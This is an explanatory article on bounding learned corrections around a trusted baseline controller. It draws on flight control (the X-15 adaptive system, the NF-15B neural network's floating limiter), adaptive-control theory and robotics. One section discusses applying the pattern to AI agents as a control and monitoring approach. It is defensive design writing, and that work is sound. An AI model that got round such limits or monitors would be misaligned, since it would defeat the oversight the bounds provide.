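# Confining learned components to bounded corrections on a verified baseline

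## What does it mean to confine learning to bounded corrections?

Confining learning to bounded corrections is a design pattern for automatic systems. A trusted controller produces the main output, and a component trained on data may adjust that output up to a fixed limit. The pattern developed in flight control, where engineers wanted aircraft that could adapt to damage without giving full control to a program whose behaviour nobody could fully predict. Robotics researchers have since adopted it, and some people hope to build language models and AI agents (language models that take actions through software tools) in the same way.

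Home heating is a good example. A thermostat switches the heat on and off to hold a room near a target temperature, which engineers call the setpoint. In winter, a house's controller might follow a simple rule that sets this target to 20 °C when people are in and 18 °C when they are out. Both are ordinary values. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 °C as the usual winter value under ASHRAE 55, an American comfort standard, and the rule-based controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) drops to 18 °C in unoccupied periods.

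Now the owner adds a component trained on past weather and energy use. It might predict that a sunny morning will warm the house, and lower the setpoint in response. The designers allow it to move the setpoint by one degree at most. When it works well, it saves some gas. If it breaks and outputs a correction of sixty degrees upward, the setpoint rises by only one degree.

The 20-and-18 rule is the *baseline*, meaning the trusted controller, policy or procedure that acts when the learned component contributes nothing. The *correction* is what the learned component adds, which robotics papers call the residual. The one-degree limit is a *bound* only if something other than the learned component enforces it. Penalising large shifts during training would make them rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

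### The basic form

In symbols, the pattern is a sum with a cap on one of its terms:

$$\text{action} = \text{baseline}(\text{state}) + \text{correction}(\text{state}), \qquad |\text{correction}(\text{state})| \le \varepsilon$$

The state is what the system measures at that moment, which here is the room temperature, the weather and the time of day. The action is the setpoint, and ε is one degree. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) wrote the sum in this form for robot arms in *Residual Policy Learning*, but without the cap. *Policy Decorator* (2024), another robot-learning paper, adds the cap because large departures from the baseline's path usually end in failure, and the correction is only meant to improve the finer parts of the task.

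The usual way to enforce the cap is to clip the learned component's output x to max(−ε, min(ε, x)). If ε is one degree, an output of 0.4 stays the same, 60 becomes 1, and −3 becomes −1. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this hard clamping. They also describe smooth versions, such as tanh(x) for a limit of 1, which approach the limit gradually instead of meeting it at a corner.

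A robot's correction is a list of numbers, one for each joint, and it can be capped in more than one way. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) caps both the correction's overall magnitude and each joint's entry. The overall cap prevents all the joints from reaching their individual limits at once, and the per-joint caps prevent a single joint from using up the overall limit. The limit ε can also vary. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit that depends on the robot arm's current state.

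A limit on the correction is different from a limit on the final action. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes learned heating control in an occupied house, where a fixed layer of software blocked any setpoint below 17 °C. That rules out a freezing house, but the learned controller can still pick any higher setpoint the thermostat accepts. Under the one-degree correction, the permitted range moves with the baseline, from 19–21 °C when people are in to 17–19 °C when they are out. Both limits happen to have the same 17 °C minimum, but the limit on the correction gives the learned component a much narrower range.

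### What a bound can limit

The simplest way to bound a correction is to limit its size, as some helicopters do. Key and Heffley (2002), in *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response*, describe US Army helicopters in which an automatic stabilising system acts on the rotor controls through a fast motor, or servo. The servo can move the controls by only about 10% of the pilot's stick travel in either direction. This limit guards against a *hardover*, in which a component commands a rapid, sustained movement to its extreme. If the servo goes hardover, the pilot still has 90% of the control to counter it.

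Engineers use *authority* to mean the share of a system's total power to act that a component may use, which for the servo is 10%. A learned component that shifts a setpoint by one degree has far less authority than one that runs the boiler directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues compare learned heating controllers partly by authority, since tuning an existing control loop, choosing its setpoints and replacing it all require different amounts.

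The same helicopters carry another servo that can move the controls through their full range, but only at about 10% of that range per second. A runaway therefore takes about ten seconds to travel from one end to the other, which gives the pilot time to react. On its own, a rate bound does little more than slow a failure, because a slow movement can still cover the full range. But it is useful alongside a size bound. Without a rate bound, a heating component could stay within the one-degree limit while jumping between +1 and −1 every few minutes, which would switch the boiler on and off far more often than its makers intended.

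Designers can also limit a gain, which is a number that multiplies a signal. Jayasinghe and colleagues multiply the learned correction by an overall gain, which rises when the robot is performing badly and shrinks as it recovers, and by a separate gain for each joint. Both kinds of gain have a ceiling, but the product can still be too large if the learned output is very large. The size limits therefore still have to apply at the end, as they do in this design. A heating engineer might use a gain limit differently, letting the learned part adjust how strongly the thermostat reacts to a given error, within a range.

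For systems that pick their output at random from many candidates, as language models do, the natural approach is to limit how far the output probabilities can move from the baseline's. A *ratio bound* limits how many times more likely any output can become than it was under the baseline. If the baseline gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million replies and the ratio bound is 10, the adjusted system gives it at most once in a hundred thousand. Another common measure is the *KL divergence*, an average (in units called nats) of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Because it is an average, it can stay small while some very rare output becomes much more common.

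In this pattern, the bound is also measured from a fixed baseline. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) mentions standard training methods that instead limit the KL divergence between one version of a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) and the next. This keeps each training step small, but many small steps can take the policy far from where it started.

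When a component chooses among separate options instead of setting an amount, the bound can be a menu. The heating component might be able to choose only "eco", "normal" or "warm". Even a short menu can grant a lot of authority, depending on what its items do. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language-model agents three tools, one to read files, one to write them and one to run Python code. Python programs can do a great many things, even with some dangerous modules blocked.

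### What "verified" covers

A baseline is *verified* when proof or systematic analysis shows that it meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking whether the engineers built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. The heating rule could pass verification but fail validation, because a setpoint that never drops below 17 °C may meet the specification and still be too cold for a newborn. The assumptions matter as much as the requirement, because engineers usually verify a mathematical model of the house or aircraft, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real one differs too much from the model.

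They normally analyse the *closed loop*, meaning the controller and the thing it controls, each responding to the other. The thermostat heats the room, the temperature changes, and the thermostat acts on the new reading. Hobbs and colleagues treat safety as a property of this loop that has no meaning without a controller. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It meets the requirement at that instant because it hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

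A small correction does not necessarily have a small effect. Each correction changes the state, which affects the next action of both the baseline and the learned component. The disturbance dies away in a well-damped loop, but in a poorly damped one, a run of tiny corrections can push the system further and further off course. The size of ε alone is therefore a poor guide to how far the system will deviate.

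Every verification also has an *operating region*, the set of states and conditions that it covers. Cao and colleagues define theirs as an explicit mathematical set. From any state in the set, the baseline keeps the system within the set and moves it towards the desired resting point. For the house, the region might be "boiler working, windows shut, at least −15 °C outside". If someone leaves a window open at −25 °C, the verification doesn't apply to the baseline, with or without a correction.

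### Three promises

People who favour the pattern promise three things for it, and a given system can deliver one of them without the others.

The most important safety promise of a bounded correction is that a failed learner can do only limited damage. To check this, engineers assume that the learned component produces the worst output the bound allows, at the worst moment, and work out whether the system can still operate safely. They don't need to know how the component works or whether the output came from a bug, bad data or sabotage. The same reasoning applies to systems without learned components. The helicopter patent *High Authority Stability and Control Augmentation System* (Atkins, Harris and Griffith, 2020) describes a system that sorts sensor readings into trusted and un-trusted ones, computes commands from each, and adds them together. The system limits the un-trusted part to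 a magnitude that would be safe for the helicopter even if the data were wrong. The US Code of Federal Regulations sets a similar requirement for the finished aircraft. *§ 29.672 Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems* requires that a helicopter that depends on such a system to meet the rules on flight characteristics stay safely controllable after any single failure of the system, at any speed or altitude within its approved limits.

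A designer can rely on the bound ε only if someone has shown that it is small enough throughout the operating region. Kim and colleagues derive their limit from a stability analysis, so the arm's error stays within a known envelope whatever the learned part outputs. Choosing ε because it looks small limits the size of the correction but doesn't guarantee that the resulting error will stay within such an envelope.

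Another promised benefit is that the robot can start training at the baseline's level of performance, rather than flailing as it would if it learned from scratch. This depends on how the correction is introduced. Silver and colleagues and Cao and colleagues set the last layer of the neural network to zero, so that the correction is exactly zero everywhere before training starts. *Policy Decorator* starts with a random correction but phases it in, at first applying it on only a fraction of the steps and using the baseline alone on the rest.

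Starting the correction at zero guarantees baseline performance only at the start of training. Silver and colleagues warn that training can make even a perfect baseline worse if the critic, the part of the learner that estimates how good each action is, starts out poor. They therefore train the critic alone for a while before letting the correction change. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the bound. An unbounded correction that starts at zero still begins at the baseline's level, though it may end up anywhere. A bounded correction with random starting values can be somewhat worse than the baseline from the start.

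The most commercially appealing promise of this approach is that only the small trusted part needs full verification, which can be very demanding. In commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, safety requirements must hold under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is over 100,000 years, so nobody will establish such a figure for a neural network through test flights. A simple controller may be possible to verify by analysis instead. Cao and colleagues therefore use a simple stabilising controller for safety, because it is easier to certify than a deep network with the same cautious behaviour built in, and use the network to improve performance.

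Hobbs and colleagues add that checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when they change the main controller. They discuss safety filters, which replace a proposed action with the nearest one judged safe, and switching, which hands control back to a trusted controller when a monitor detects trouble. The argument also applies to clipping, provided the analysis covers the baseline together with every correction the bound permits, not just the baseline. The trusted part also includes the few lines of code that do the clipping, since a fault there removes the bound.

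Many systems use the formula without a verified baseline. Jayasinghe and colleagues use a trained neural network as the baseline and freeze it before adding corrections. They assume that it tolerates moderate disturbances, which they describe as an observation about how such networks behave, not a certified property. The arithmetic is the same as in a certified design, but the bound guarantees only closeness to a baseline that has worked so far.

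### The hope for AI agents, and the obvious doubt

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats verified safety limits at run time as a practical complement to other checks, particularly while realistic learned systems cannot be completely verified. Yu and colleagues cite the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of switching, as evidence that a verified part can enforce safety however complex or opaque the main controller is. If that also held for language models, people could use a very capable model without first having to understand it, which makes the approach attractive for AI agents. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, is an attempt in this direction. Learned agents propose, a validated solver or similar algorithm serves as the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between them.

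Agents rarely have a verified baseline. The thermostat has one because somebody could write down what it should do. Nobody has a proven procedure for answering a week's email to which a language model could make small corrections. It is also hard to define a small correction to an email, since changing one word can turn a refusal into an acceptance. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) contrasts agents with conventional software, whose behaviour has a formal specification, and argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language-model advice in industry, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent check but explicitly states that it does not inherit the formal safety guarantees. Some agent tasks do contain a part that someone can verify,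 as *GURU*'s solver suggests. For the others, a designer needs a substitute baseline, perhaps an older model that people trust from experience, which is much weaker support than a proof.

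## Why did adaptive controllers need limits?

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. Engineers began building them in the 1950s, when new aircraft flew across such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that no single setting suited the whole range. The part that makes the adjustments is an early form of learned component, although it usually tunes a few numbers rather than a neural network. Early designers gave this part a lot of freedom. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) repeats an older name for the period, the "brave era", because engineers flight-tested ideas after very little analysis.

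### How the MH-96 adapted

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet (107 km), where the air is so thin that moving the tail surfaces has almost no effect. A few minutes later, on the way down, the same movement could turn the aircraft sharply.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, an adaptive controller on one of the three X-15s. The controller compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast an ideal aircraft would rotate after the same stick movement. It multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the ideal closely, but too high a gain makes the corrections overshoot and the aircraft oscillate.

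The MH-96 kept its gain near that edge. It raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then lowered it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, rebuilt the mechanism in simulation. A filter picks out the part of the controller's output near 0.5 Hz, where signs of instability would show, and the gain computer compares its size with a threshold:

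$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

Here δ_ad is the controller's output, G_f is the filter and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The controller could therefore adjust to thin or dense air without measuring the air.

It flew 65 times, and in NASA's report the pilot judged it vastly superior to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But the gain differed from its intended value most of the time. Sharp stick movements and electrical noise could set off the oscillation detector and lower the gain when the pilot needed it. During re-entry, slack in the control linkage hid the oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum for too long.

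Large commands caused a more dangerous failure. The tail surfaces could move at only about 26 degrees per second, and a fast command could require more. The large, slow signals from such a command also saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation the detector was measuring. The gain then rose too far, and the aircraft oscillated with its surfaces moving at their maximum rate. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in pitch could take away roll control, and on two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

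The MH-96 had limits, but they didn't prevent this. Its gain had a ceiling, which had to be high enough for thin air and was therefore far too high for dense air. Its servo could move the surfaces only part of the way from their trim position, the resting point around which it worked. But a slower loop moved the trim position to follow the servo, to give the system the full range. The servo's limit therefore restricted the surfaces only over short periods.

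### The flight of 15 November 1967

Dydek and colleagues reconstruct the X-15's only fatal flight from the radio transcript. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and the pilot, Michael Adams, switched to backups. He then rocked the wings, as planned, but too far. The heading began to drift, and when the aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, its nose was 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued during the descent until the nose pointed at right angles to the flight path, and the aircraft entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was now in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

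NASA's report attributes the last stage to the saturation problem described above. Without effective damping, the aircraft kept pitching, rolling and yawing until the forces exceeded what its structure could withstand.

Dydek and colleagues tested whether a single fault could explain the whole sequence. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of control effectiveness on one of the two tail surfaces that handle pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at around 15 degrees, departed from its path near the peak and went into a spin. The adaptive gain also oscillated. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one did not rock its wings excessively, and it never recovered from its spin, probably because the simulation didn't include the pilot's spin-recovery techniques.

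Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on what Adams could see and know. Using reconstructed flight data, they describe failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected his decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and they criticise the interface design. The cockpit could be confusing. According to NASA's earlier report, a bar on the main attitude display normally showed sideslip, but pilots usually switched it to show heading error at high altitude. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation also named vertigo as a contributing factor, and the board recommended a heading display for the control room. NASA later reopened the case, and Dennehy, Orr and colleagues tried to resolve remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed.

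The two accounts are largely compatible. The simulation shows that a fault on one surface could have been enough, but its "pilot" is a simple control loop that corrects only speed and altitude, so it can't show whether a pilot with clear instruments would have stopped the drift in heading. The evidence against the MH-96 is strongest for the final dive, where both NASA's report and Dydek and colleagues find that its oscillation prevented recovery.

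### Model reference adaptive control

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. Neither did the MIT rule of 1958, which adjusted a controller's parameter in whichever direction reduced the error. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) that this rule could become unstable when there was too much lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. From the 1960s, researchers instead derived the adjustment from a stability proof, which resulted in *model reference adaptive control*.

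Hovakimyan and colleagues explain it with a system that has one state, x, which could be an aircraft's roll rate:

$$\dot{x} = -a_m x + b\,(u + \theta x)$$

The dot means rate of change, u is the control command, and b is its known effectiveness. The designer chooses a_m, which sets how quickly the aircraft should respond. The unknown constant θ represents how the real aircraft differs from the desired one.

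The first step is to write down a *reference model*, which is the response the designer wants to a pilot's command r:

$$\dot{x}_m = -a_m x_m + a_m r$$

If the controller knew θ, it could cancel the unwanted term exactly. It uses an estimate θ̂ instead:

$$u = -\hat\theta x + \frac{a_m}{b}\,r$$

It then measures the *tracking error*, e = x_m − x, and changes the estimate by an *update law*:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\Gamma x e$$

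Suppose the aircraft is rolling to the right, but more slowly than the reference model. Both x and e are positive, so θ̂ falls, which increases u and rolls the aircraft faster. The adaptation gain Γ sets how quickly θ̂ changes.

The proof uses a single quantity that combines both errors, with θ̃ = θ̂ − θ:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \frac{b}{2\Gamma}\tilde\theta^2, \qquad \dot V = -a_m e^2 \le 0$$

The update law cancels the terms containing the unknown θ, so V cannot grow. Both errors therefore stay bounded, and a further step shows that the tracking error goes to zero. The estimate θ̂ may still be wrong. For example, if the aircraft is flying straight and x is zero, the update law does not change θ̂, however inaccurate it is.

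### The Rohrs counterexample

The proof requires the equation to describe the aircraft completely. Real aircraft have actuators that take time to move and structures that bend. Engineers call these effects *unmodelled dynamics* when the equation leaves them out. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues presented a simulation in which seemingly harmless unmodelled dynamics, fast and heavily damped, made an adaptive controller unstable.

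*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a plant (the thing under control) with a time constant of one second, which the designer wants to respond three times as fast. A feedback gain of 1 would achieve this exactly if there were no unmodeled dynamics. Even with those dynamics, the loop is stable at any fixed gain between 1 and about 17, which leaves a lot of room for error. The adaptive controller starts at a gain of 0.65.

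The command is a constant plus an oscillation at about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency, the plant and the extra dynamics together delay the response by half a cycle, so feedback that should oppose a motion reinforces it. The tracking error can't go to zero. The update law keeps adding up the product of x and e, which doesn't average out to zero, so the gain slowly rises. Engineers call this *parameter drift*. Once the gain passes about 17, the loop becomes unstable.

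Drift can be slow enough that a short test could easily miss it. When Hussain and colleagues limited the gain, it took almost 23 minutes of simulated time to settle at the limit. Avoiding the one bad frequency wouldn't be enough either, because unmeasured disturbances at any frequency could also make Rohrs's system unstable, as Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) note in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*. They say the "ideological controversy" that followed led other researchers to study the robustness of adaptive controllers.

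### Dead zones, leakage and projection

One remedy is a *dead zone*, which switches off the update law when the tracking error is below a threshold. The designer sets the threshold at the largest error that noise and disturbances alone could cause. If it is too low, the parameters can still drift, and if it is too high, adaptation stops when it could still reduce the error. The error from unmodelled dynamics also grows with the signals in the loop, so a fixed threshold may end up too low.

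*Leakage* keeps adaptation on but constantly pulls the estimate back towards zero, or towards some other trusted value. The simplest version, the σ-modification, adds one term to the update law:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\Gamma x e - \Gamma\sigma\hat\theta$$

Leakage has the drawback of also pulling a correct estimate away from its correct value. A variant called the e-modification makes the pull proportional to the size of the tracking error, so it weakens as tracking improves. Dobrokhodov and colleagues judge that such fixes compromise adaptation to varying degrees and could not always predictably prevent drift, although some of the fixes restored stability in their own tests. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare modified update laws to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large parameters during training. Like that penalty, leakage discourages large values but doesn't set a fixed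 limit on them.

*Projection* sets a limit on the adapted parameter. The update law works normally while the parameter is well inside an allowed range. Near the edge, the algorithm slows outward movement, reducing it to zero at the limit, so the parameter can't pass the limit whatever the plant does. Inward movement continues at full speed. In the Rohrs example, Hussain and colleagues set the limit on the gain at 16.7 and start slowing the updates at about 15. At a gain of 16, outward updates run at about 42% of their normal speed.

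Limiting the parameter doesn't automatically keep the aircraft stable. Hussain and colleagues prove that every signal stays bounded, whatever the (bounded) command, if the parameter starts within its limit and these conditions hold:

- The plant has one state, and its unknown coefficient lies within a known range, from −ā to ā.
- The range in which the updates run at full speed extends beyond ā + |a_m|, so that it includes the ideal gain for every plant the designer considers possible.
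- The unmodelled dynamics are stable, and the whole loop would also be stable with the gain fixed at its limit, for every one of those plants.
- A thin layer at the edge of the range meets a technical condition, which keeps the loop stable when the gain is slightly inside the limit.

The range must be wide enough to meet the second condition but narrow enough to meet the third. In the Rohrs example, a wide choice of limits meets both, but with slower unmodelled dynamics there could be none that does. To check the third condition, the designer must also know quite a lot about the dynamics that the model leaves out.

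Bounded signals aren't necessarily well-behaved. With a constant command of 10, the simulated system settled into a permanent cycle, with the parameter repeatedly leaving the edge region and returning to it. Projection also limits only the gain θ̂, so the correction θ̂x can still be very large when x is large.

### L1 adaptive control and its critics

Fast adaptation reduces the tracking error sooner but makes the loop less tolerant of delay. Engineers measure this tolerance by the phase margin, the extra lag in degrees that a loop can take before it becomes unstable. In a simple example from Hovakimyan and colleagues, the calculated phase margin is about 18 degrees when the adaptation gain Γ is 10, 6 degrees when it is 100 and 2 degrees when it is 1,000.

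*L1 adaptive control* has two parts. A predictor simulates the plant using the current estimate, and the update law adjusts that estimate using the difference between the predicted and measured states. A low-pass filter C(s) lets slow changes in the command through and weakens fast ones before they reach the plant, so adaptation can run very fast inside the controller without sending rapid oscillations to the aircraft. In the same example, the phase margin now approaches 90 degrees as the adaptation gain Γ grows.

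The filter has to satisfy a condition of its own:

$$\|H(s)\,(1 - C(s))\,\theta\|_{L_1} < 1$$

H(s) describes how the plant responds to a command, and 1 − C(s) is the part that the filter removes. The L1 norm, which gives the method its name, is the largest possible ratio of peak output to peak input. The condition requires whatever the filter leaves uncorrected to shrink each time it goes round the loop. A filter that passes faster changes makes the condition easier to satisfy but reduces the tolerance of delay.

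Like a rate bound, the filter only delays a steady but wrong correction, so protection against a hardover still requires a size limit.

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, argue that the filter makes adaptation pointless. Their argument is short enough to follow in the one-state example, with b = 1, no pilot command and the simplest filter, which has bandwidth k. The filtered control law is

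$$\dot u = -k\,(u + \hat\theta x)$$

The plant equation says that u + θx equals ẋ + a_m x. Substituting this and integrating gives, apart from a constant set by the starting conditions,

$$u = -kx - k a_m\!\int x\,dt - k\!\int \tilde\theta x\,dt$$

The first two terms are a PI controller, a common type that responds to the present error and its accumulated total. Neither gain depends on the unknown θ, so an engineer could build this controller without adaptation. The adaptive part appears only in the last term, as a disturbance θ̃x that goes to zero if the system stays bounded. Ortega and Panteley prove the same result for linear plants with more states. They also prove that if the PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller can't guarantee bounded signals either. In their view, L1 control has succeeded in applications because PI controllers are robust.

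A separate critique, *L1-Adaptive Control*, finds that adding the filter to standard adaptive control makes performance worse on a simple plant.

Hovakimyan's group rejects the criticism. Its *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* accepts that, in a simple case, adding the predictor and the filter to a PI controller produces the L1 structure. But it argues that these additions matter because they let the integrator run as fast as the computer allows, so the controller can compensate for rapidly changing uncertainties. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström, 2013) also concedes that "adaptive" may be the wrong word for a special case in which the loop is linear.

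The reply doesn't overturn the proof, which concerns linear plants with constant unknown parameters. The claimed advantage is for unknowns that change quickly, and a fair test would compare the adaptive controller with a well-tuned PI controller under those conditions. Where the two perform equally well, the PI controller is the better choice for a safety-critical system because it is much easier to verify.

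### Adding adaptation to a baseline

Dydek and colleagues also designed a replacement for the MH-96 that adds an adaptive correction to the output of a conventional baseline controller, whose gains are calculated in advance for many flight conditions. The reference model is the behaviour the baseline would produce on an undamaged aircraft, so the adaptive part only has to restore the baseline's performance after a fault. The controller also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from control surfaces reaching their limits and leaves that part out of the update law, since no change of gain could remove it.

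In simulation, this controller recovered from the same 80% loss of effectiveness and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues conclude that it would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. The simulation does not support so strong a conclusion, because its pilot could not misread an instrument. Their equations also limit how far a surface can move, whereas NASA traced the MH-96's in-flight losses of control largely to limits on how fast the surfaces could move.

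## How did bounded corrections perform in flight?

NASA has flown jets and a Moon rocket with adaptive corrections added to their conventional controllers. The first of the jets was an F-15 that carried a neural network.

### A neural network on an F-15

The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, which are small extra surfaces ahead of the wing. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes its controller. The baseline used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which surface movements would produce the rotation set by a reference model. A conventional feedback loop reduced the remaining error, and the network then added its own correction in roll, pitch and yaw.

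It was a very small network. As Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, it was essentially a weighted sum. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch error, its accumulated total and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and one adjustable weight for each input. The weights changed in flight by an update law:

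$$\dot{W} = -G\,(U_{err} B_a + L\,|U_{err}|\,W)$$

W is the list of weights, B_a is the list of inputs, U_err is the output of the feedback loop, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L is e-modification leakage. The engineers also added dead zones 20% wider than the errors they saw in fairly aggressive simulated flying without failures, and capped the size of each weight.

These measures limited the learning but couldn't protect against a fault in the computer that ran it. The aircraft's main flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers considered a hardover the worst likely failure. The pilot required that disengaging the network never change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

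### Why a 6 g limit allowed 10.5 g

The first protection was a monitor that disengaged the network whenever a quantity such as the aircraft's angle of attack, roll rate or acceleration left its permitted range. Larson and colleagues tested it by simulating a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the monitor's threshold, so the network stayed engaged throughout a response that the engineers considered unacceptable.

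A lower threshold would have caught the pitch hardover sooner. But the test programme included deliberate 4 g turns, and a threshold low enough to stop a hardover in time might have tripped during them.

The engineers limited the network's command before the aircraft responded to it, using a *floating limiter* that allows large corrections only if they build up slowly. An aircraft with a jammed control surface may need a large and lasting correction, and a fixed cap high enough to allow it would also have let through a hardover, a sudden command to full deflection.

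### How the floating limiter worked

Each axis had its own limiter, which worked as follows:

1. When the network engages, the limiter places a window around its current command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed.
2. The window keeps moving to centre itself on the command, but no faster than a set *drift rate*.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter holds it there, so it can continue only at the drift rate.
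4. A *persistence counter* starts, and a signal tells the network to stop learning. Without this freeze, the network could keep adapting to an error that the limiter itself was causing.
5. If the command is still at the edge when the counter runs out, the flight computers disengage the network and return to the baseline.

There are also fixed outer limits, and a command that crosses one of them disengages the network immediately.

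The pitch settings limited how far a runaway command could move. The network commanded angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared. The window setting was 52, the outer limit was 300, and the counter ran for a tenth of a second. A runaway command that started at the centre of the window could therefore jump by at most 52. At the fastest pitch drift rate, 90 per second, it could add another 9 before the network disengaged. A slow correction, by contrast, could approach the outer limit within a few seconds.

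With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. An aircraft in level flight experiences 1 g, so the change was about 1.3 g, which met the pilot's requirement.

The right drift rate depended on the situation. Before any failure, the network had little to correct, so the engineers set the drift rate in pitch to only 1 per second. After a failure, they raised it for a three-second transition and then changed it again for the rest of the flight. They chose separate rates for each type and size of failure, which they could do because they triggered the failures themselves and knew in advance which one would occur. In an aircraft with real damage, another system would first have to identify the failure, or the designers would have to use one compromise rate for all failures.

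Larson and colleagues then checked the limiter against the strength of the airframe. They simulated rolls and hard turns, using a separate run to insert a hardover at each half-second, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. The team didn't fly a test if any run loaded part of the structure beyond 80% of its design limit. They made an exception if further analysis showed that the simulated stick movements had partly caused the excess load and runs with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit. In one case with faulty canards, the hardover reached 11 g without the limiter and loaded the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit. With the limiter, it reached about 2.5 g. All of these hardover results come from simulation.

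The limiter also caused false trips. In a few simulations of the largest failures, it disengaged the network during a manoeuvre or almost as soon as the network engaged, usually because of the pitch command. The engineers had used pre-programmed stick movements, and the problem went away when they instead used recorded stick movements from human pilots, who compensated for the failure. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that in real flights the limiter caused no false trips with normal piloting but disengaged the network a few times during aggressive flying. This is a significant weakness because a pilot in a damaged aircraft may have to fly aggressively and would then lose the correction.

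The engineers would have preferred to monitor the structural loads directly. Bomben and colleagues describe an attempt to run a model of those loads on board, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. They later concluded that it wouldn't have been accurate enough anyway. The limiter therefore bounded the network's command, which the computer could measure, and the team relied on simulation to show that this also kept the loads acceptable.

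### Flying a destabilised F-15

The F-15's canards normally moved with the angle of attack, which made the aircraft neutrally stable, meaning it tended neither to return to its original attitude after a disturbance nor to move further away. To simulate damage, the engineers multiplied this canard movement by a number. A multiplier of 1 changed nothing, while a negative multiplier reversed the movement and destabilised the aircraft.

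Bosworth measured how close the aircraft came to instability with the network off and on. The table gives the phase margin and the drop in controller gain (converted from decibels) that the aircraft could tolerate.

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Tolerable fall in gain, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° | 46% | 52% |
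| −1.0 | 41° | 47° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 12° | not flown | 7% | not flown |

The network made little difference to the mildest failure but a large one to the more severe failures. At −1.5, it restored almost all of the phase margin. These margins come from flight measurements, but they are approximate because the network's weights changed during each measurement. Bosworth calculated the margins with the weights fixed at their average values, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary.

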